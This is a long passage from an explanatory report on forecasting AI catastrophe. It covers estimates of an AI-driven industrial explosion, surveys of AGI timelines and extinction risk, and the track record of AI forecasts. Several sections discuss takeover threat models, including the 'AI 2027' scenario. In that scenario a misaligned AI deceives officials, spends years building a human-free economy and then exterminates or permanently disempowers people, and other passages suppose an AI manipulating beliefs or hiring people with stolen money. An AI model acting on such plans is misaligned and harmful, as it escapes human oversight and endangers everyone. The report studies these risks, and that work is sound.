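Some researchers expect AI to build that industry very quickly, in what they call an industrial explosion, by analogy with the intelligence explosion that some expect in software. Today, extra factories are little use without extra workers. If AI could run robots, factories could make the workers too, and growth would be limited mainly by how fast the machines could copy themselves.

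In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots did the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to human consumption, doubling would take 20 months. The estimate assumes AGI but no superintelligence or new technology. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

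The economy would take longer to speed up, because it has few robots today and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's simulation, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is true over the long run, but a few years is most of a five-year forecast.

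In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They divide the explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, so it would take about ten years at Binder's pace and ten weeks at one doubling a week. Binder's figure is based on existing production methods. For weekly doubling, AI would have to invent much better methods and build the first machines using today's factories.

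The phase in which AI directs human labour matters most for a five-year forecast. It requires people willing to follow the AI's instructions, but no robots, and it could start in existing factories, warehouses and construction firms. People would probably be willing because it would be profitable. Binder expects factory employment to rise at the start of the boom, and expects countries that refuse to take part to fall behind those that do. Everyone would see the boom, but few would have a reason to consider it a threat.

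But an economy could grow a lot while still depending on people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in every 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is almost as good for the economy as full automation, but if an AI killed everyone, its factories would stop because no one would be left to do the remaining tasks.

### Why *AI 2027* waits until 2030

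In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives around December 2027, but people survive until mid-2030, and life looks fairly good for most of that time. Filan asked Lifland on AXRP why such a capable AI would take so long. Lifland said the authors did not feel strongly about the exact gap. They reasoned that the AI loses very little by waiting, because humans have almost no chance of taking back control, and that it can use the time to make sure it will survive without them. The AI spends 2028 and 2029 on an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and power plants in special zones that the American and Chinese governments have set aside.

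Lifland admitted that it might be odd for the AI to be sure that people will not turn against it but not yet sure that it can live without them. Waiting also carries some risk, since a natural disaster could happen in the meantime. The scenario nonetheless agrees with the RAND study that an AI planning to exterminate humanity would first need an economy that runs without humans.

An AI might also never kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do so below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Once an AI controlled everything, keeping people alive would slow its building programme only slightly, so even a very faint concern for them could be enough reason to do it.

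### Two catastrophes, two dates

A five-year forecast of catastrophe would come true if people permanently lost control to an AI within that time, even if everyone survived. This is the main objection to the RAND study from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such threats. Its 2025 reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate what people believe or hire them with stolen money. Once in control, it might never cause extinction, but if it did, it could use any means and take any amount of time.

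The reply is right that control takes much less than extermination, but the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor model of permanent loss of control. It followed four days of fighting against an invading army, and the Netherlands was free again five years later because its allies had survived. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to defeat or win over every power that could undo its takeover, or be sure that none would try. A commenter also defended the RAND team, which chose to study extinction and never claimed that lesser disasters were harmless.

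The difference changes the dates a lot. A five-year forecast made in December 2026 expires in December 2031. This table shows the latest the AI could be built for the forecast to come true, under different assumptions about what happens after that.

| Outcome by December 2031 | Delay after the AI exists | The AI must exist by |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control, at once | None | December 2031 |
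| Extinction after ten weekly doublings of industry | 10 weeks | October 2031 |
| Extinction on the schedule in *AI 2027* | 2½ years | Mid-2029 |
| Extinction after electricity generation doubles at Binder's pace | 4 years | December 2027 |

The AI in the bottom row only has to be AGI, while *AI 2027*'s schedule starts from superintelligence. Nobody knows how large an industry an AI would need, so any of these delays could be wrong. Still, they imply that AI would have to arrive much sooner to cause extinction within the window than to cause a loss of control, unless industry can grow at close to Forethought's fastest rate. Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder, an early milestone on the way to superintelligence, is January 2030. If an Automated Coder arrived then and extinction followed on *AI 2027*'s schedule, it would come after the window ends.

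Permanent loss of control and extinction therefore need separate probabilities. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of permanent loss of control within five years, and thinks extinction would eventually follow in half of those cases. That makes a 10% chance of a takeover within five years that eventually ends in extinction. If only a third of those extinctions happened before the deadline, the chance of extinction within five years would be a little over 3%. Researchers often quote a single "p(doom)", which Axios defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Readers can't tell from that number alone whether it is the chance of losing control (20% in this example) or of extinction within five years (about 3%).

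Loss of control is also harder to observe than extinction. In *AI 2027*, people pass the point of no return while officials still believe they are in charge, and the next two years look prosperous. A forecast of extinction by 2031 will be plainly true or false in 2032, but it might still be unclear then whether a forecast of permanent loss of control was right.

### The same date for AGI, a different date for danger

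Ajeya Cotra thinks that disagreement about how quickly AI will transform the physical world explains much of the disagreement about risk. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that many people who worry little about extinction have come to expect AGI within ten years or even five, but they expect a very slow takeoff after it.

Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by how fast fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers from mid-2028. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or less. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and machines, but the world still becomes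 unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or continue at its present pace.

By the end of 2031, three and a half years after Cotra's hypothetical starting date, physical technology would have advanced by about five years if AI made progress 1.5 times as fast, 35 years if it made progress ten times as fast, and 350 years if a hundred times as fast. Defenders would know roughly what they were facing if an AI had five years' worth of new technology, but probably not if it had 350 years' worth. A country's six-month lead would be an inconvenience to its rival at 1.5 times the speed and overwhelming at a hundred times.

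Even people who take a fast takeoff seriously give a slow one substantial weight. Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but that his 80th percentile was ten years or a little more. So he gives at least a one-in-five chance that takeoff alone would last more than ten years, and a higher chance that it would last more than five. He also warned against adding medians. His median dates for an Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The wait for an Automated Coder and the wait after it could each be very long, which makes the median of the total later than the sum of the medians. Adding two years to January 2030 therefore probably gives too early a date for superintelligence by his own estimates, and even that date falls just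 outside the five-year window.

Cotra's measure works better for extinction than for loss of control, because an AI that took over by advising a company and then a government would need little new physical technology. Two people could agree about robots and batteries but disagree about how readily officials would hand over their decisions. Cotra also suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Someone who predicts mild AGI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later expects more time to prepare than someone who predicts AGI by a stricter definition in 2032 and superintelligence within months.

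## What dates and risks do experts and forecasters give, and why do they differ?

In early 2026, a panel of several hundred experts and a gathering of people who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity gave median dates for AGI that were 17 years apart. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner than either group.

### Dates from 2027 to 2116

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039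 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Their median date for AGI was 2033. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. Only 22% thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2030.

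In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

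In late July 2026, the combined estimate on Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make forecasts, was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in November 2030. The estimate was April 2033 in a copy of the page saved in February by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, so the forecast date moved more than two years earlier in five months.

| Who answered | When | What must exist | Even odds by |
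|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, physical ones included | 2033 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
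| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes a hard Turing test, a robotics test, and tests of knowledge and coding | November 2030 |

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind give earlier dates. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In August 2025, he had said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end.

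### Different events under one name

Legg's forecast of 2027 and the panel's of 2050 could both be right if AI took 23 years to master the last few occupations. By the panel's definition, a single office job in which AI could not match an excellent professional would delay AGI, as would running costs more than five times those of a human worker. Hassabis also has a demanding definition, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Yet he expects AGI decades before the panel does.

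The panel's date also depends on expert opinion, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts could keep arguing for years after a system met the definition. Metaculus's test, as Longterm Wiki describes it, requires the AI to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, so a system that had replaced every office worker could still fail because it lacked good robot hands.

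Definitions explain less of the 17-year gap between the panel and the summit. The summit's definition is easier in some ways, because AI need only beat ordinary workers and can fail at nearly a tenth of jobs. But it includes physical work, such as barbering and building, which the panel's does not. One attendee said that leaving out this work would make the date one to three years earlier. Even with it included, the attendees expected AI to succeed much sooner than the panel did.

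A better explanation is that the panel's experts expect progress to slow down. In the same survey, the institute asked when an AI would first reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The experts' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight. At METR's older pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' answer implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Yet they expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which fits the seven-month pace, so they seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after that. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

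People can also accept the same measurements and still disagree about what will follow. METR (2025) and the institute ran a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out where the participants disagreed about AI speeding up its own development.

### How the question is put

The two dates from AI researchers in the table, 2047 and 2116, come from the same survey. AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers when machines could do every *task* and 774 others when machines could do every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But it was more than 60 years later in all three surveys since 2016.

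Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for occupations were later than those for tasks. One likely reason is that, before answering, the researchers who forecast occupations had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date. Also, only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

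A small change in the wording of a question doubled the time researchers expected AI to take. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, their combined answer was 17 years away, or about 2040. When it gave them years and asked for the probability by each one, their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

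Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that statisticians have to fit a complete probability curve to each researcher's few answers and then combine the curves. AI Impacts averages the curves, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer. The two methods could therefore produce different dates from people with identical beliefs.

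### A disputed 23%

The institute had to correct one of its own results because of wording. In mid-2025 it gave the panel three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cancer cures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match.

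But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. In November 2025 critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain to win the election.

Experts with the same belief could give three different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert could answer 26%, the average expected vote (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), or 10%, the most likely vote. An expert who misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress would answer 20%, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

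The critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. An author of the institute's report replied that panelists who expected slower progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

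By early December 2025 the institute had rewritten the report and its announcement to describe 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The authors defended the format, saying it will let them score the forecasts in 2030. They also said the problem had no large effect on the main findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each one. Both points are fair, but the correction cannot supply the probability that most readers wanted, so 23% should not be quoted as the experts' chance of rapid progress.

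### Who answers, and whom they work for

People who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophe, so few of them will be at a summit of AI safety leaders. The summit's dates and risk estimates are good evidence of what that community believes, but not of what experts in general believe. One critic within the field thought the invitees represented only about 30% of the field's thinking.

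AI Impacts took more care to avoid this problem. It invited about 20,000 authors without mentioning risk, paid those who took part, and got a response rate of 15%. Only 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else. Worried researchers may have been more likely to take part, but that does not explain the 5% median.

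Company leaders have a financial interest in predicting short timelines, which help persuade investors to pay for computing power years before it earns anything. That is a reason for caution about their forecasts, but it does not make them wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the preceding 18 months, while superforecasters predicted much slower progress than occurred.

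Anthropic's staff also expect much faster AI progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares surveys of the company's staff and of US adults, both from August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about the next four years. Staff may expect more because they stand to gain if the company does well, because they see models before the public does, or because people who expected little from AI would be less likely to work there. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

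The institute's panel can partly test whether working in the industry biases forecasts. In its first three surveys, the institute compared computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists with one another. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Working in the industry therefore seems to make little difference. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could easily have missed a bias among people like Anthropic's staff.

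Experts disagree a great deal even when they answer the same question. Across all the questions in those surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Estimates of extinction

Estimates of the risk vary even more than the dates do. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Seven people answered zero. Among the others, the 5th percentile was below one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

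The participants spent months exchanging arguments, but few changed their minds, according to Longterm Wiki. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025, so we can't tell from their records which group to trust.

The institute's later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together, but they expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. When the institute asked about a wider range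 of severe harms over the next thousand years, however, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics also saw a substantial long-term risk from advanced AI, and much of the disagreement was about how soon it would become dangerous, which is also the main question about a five-year forecast.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
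| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |

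Wording also affects these figures. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports results for three versions of its extinction question. The median was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10% for people's *inability to control* AI causing the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

The format in which people answer may affect their estimates more than anything else. In another study, the institute found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Among people who answered with odds of one in some number, and who saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison, the median was one in 15 million. People who say "5%" about an event they have hardly considered may mean only that it is unlikely.

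Attendees at the summit also used "disempowerment" to mean different things. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted as disempowerment only futures that preserve few or none of our values.

### What can a figure for 2100 tell us about 2031?

None of the 2026 surveys asked for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within five or ten years. The 2022 tournament asked about extinction by 2030, then eight years away, and the median expert and median superforecaster both put it at a small fraction of 1%.

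The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the nearest recent equivalent, from a panel surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts' median chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Even on that assumption, the risk by 2030 was only a tenth of the 10% they gave for the whole century. Their answers imply a much higher chance, about 15%, that by 2031 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

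A person's probability of catastrophe by 2100 sets a maximum for any earlier date, because a catastrophe by 2031 is also a catastrophe by 2100. At least half of the AI researchers who answered the 100-year question gave 5% or less, so those researchers could not consistently have thought that a catastrophe within five years was likely.

There is no corresponding minimum. If the summit's 25% risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, about 2% would fall in the first five years. But the risk depends on when AGI arrives, and the attendees' median date for a 25% chance of AGI was 2030. If all the risk came as soon as AGI arrived, and was the same whatever the date, the risk by 2030 would be a quarter of 25%, or about 6%. It would be higher if an early AGI were more dangerous than a late one, and close to zero if a takeover took a decade. The attendees did not say which they believed.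 Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but differences in their dates account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

Some individuals give figures for the next ten years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10%. An AI safety researcher who commented on the summit's results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction, but the colleague's estimate allowed 300 years for the extinction to happen.

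The panel's 1% is also an upper limit on its estimate for extinction, since killing everyone means killing more than 10% of people. But it doesn't cover a takeover in which an AI gained permanent control without killing many people, and the institute did not ask the panel how likely that was.

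## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

These forecasts differ too much to all be right. One way to choose between them is to check forecasters' track records, but early predictions about AI seldom included probabilities, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Someone who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated if seven of them happen, but they could have made those forecasts knowing only that about seven in ten such events happen.

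The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards knowledge as well as calibration. The penalty for each forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average penalty, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the seven events that happened cost 0.09 each and the other three cost 0.49 each, for a score of 0.21. Saying 90% for all ten would have scored 0.25. Someone who said 90% for the seven that happened and 10% for the other three would have scored 0.01.

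The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a penalty of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, and so does false modesty.

Researchers score forecasters by averaging over many forecasts, but a catastrophe that ends human control can happen only once. Suppose one person gives it a 10% chance within five years and another gives it 1%. If the five years pass safely, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, both close to a perfect 0. A safe outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, so it gives us little reason to prefer either. To tell 10% from 1%, we would need something like a hundred comparable periods, in which the first person would expect about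 ten catastrophes and the second about one. Researchers therefore test forecasters on questions with nearer deadlines, hoping that people who do well on those are also better judges of catastrophe.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer didn't beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a machine far more intelligent than any person would probably exist before 2000.

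These forecasters had almost no data on how fast machines were improving, so their failures are weak evidence against forecasts that extend a measured trend. The record also has a selection effect. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proven too early but not too late, so the list of failures would look much the same today whether AGI was two years away or 200.

The deadline for Anthropic's best-known prediction has not quite passed. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that can each work alone for days or weeks.

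In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test Anthropic's prediction. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, he argues that powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, along with most other remote work. If AI clearly can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed. Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance of coming true.

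Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, compressing the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. On that path, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September. By September it also completes most engineering tasks that would take a person many months, and by December it does virtually all research engineering. METR's trend implied much slower progress, with AI at the end of 2026 succeeding half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. Greenblatt also thought that one to four years might separate automated engineering from powerful AI. A breakthrough could close the gap, but he estimated that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend come about once a decade.

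Anthropic's prediction now looks likely to fail, though progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, far short of the September checkpoint. But METR measured a 16-hour horizon in May, more than seven months ahead of the trend Greenblatt had cited. He had expected AI to speed up engineers by about 1.75 times at the end of 2026. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written that spring, he already estimated 1.6 times for OpenAI and Anthropic. In mathematics, with the Riemann hypothesis proved, AI has arguably reached the level Anthropic described.

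Amodei's forecast dates for powerful AI have moved later. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be two years away (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*). In June he called it likely if AI's scaling laws held for another year or two, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028 (Amodei 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). By September he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he called on companies to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He hoped this would buy "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). If companies do slow down, it will be harder to tell whether a missed date means the forecast was bad.

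Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant roughly even odds. If so, a miss would give the company a Brier penalty of 0.25, as for any even-odds forecast, and give Greenblatt a penalty of 0.004. Amodei was more clearly wrong about computer code. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of it within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic put the share of its code written by Claude at 80%.

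### Predictions that came too late

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the opposite mistake. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

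| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, these give Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The four questions are closely related, since a model good at one kind of mathematics is usually good at another, so this is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The same participants were far too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the error. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air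 removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute says this is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, the results give some support to methods that start from a trend line, and are a reason to ask for good evidence when someone expects the trend to change.

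More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected the best 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened.

A forecast in the paper *Think Fast* quickly went out of date. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers check it for signs of trouble. *Think Fast* measured models' time horizon without written reasoning, meaning how long a task they can do without writing anything down. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*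 reported that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

That figure depends heavily on an assumption. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. Leaving out the ten near-perfect benchmarks instead gives nine minutes, which is still beyond the level forecast for 2028.

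### A year of forecasts in detail

AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people to predict how AI would change during 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and they expected more from AI than almost anyone else. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Nearly three-quarters had worked in or studied AI, usually for no more than five years.

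Some participants also gave 80% intervals. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those intervals should have contained the result.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts' reference score is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
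| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

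Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, though they look less precise relative to how much each score changed. Participants expected nearly twice the actual gain on SWE-Bench Verified and a little over half the actual gain on Cybench. On Cybench, some participants had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

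The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

Forecasts of AGI can swing in the same way. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade, then reversed his view two months later after trying newer ones. Wiblin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising steadily and quickly throughout. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original *AI 2027* timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in April 2026. Changing direction isn't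 a fault in itself, because forecasters who could tell that their next revision would be towards an earlier date should already have made it.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go up, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. Many participants doubted that a model could devise a truly new weapons threat, and they didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Either would have been enough for the higher weapons rating.

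Participants' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct figure, participants who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

### How is *AI 2027* doing?

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have twice graded their own scenario, expressing most of the results as a percentage of the pace they predicted. If the scenario has something taking 13 months and it actually takes 20, the result is 65%.

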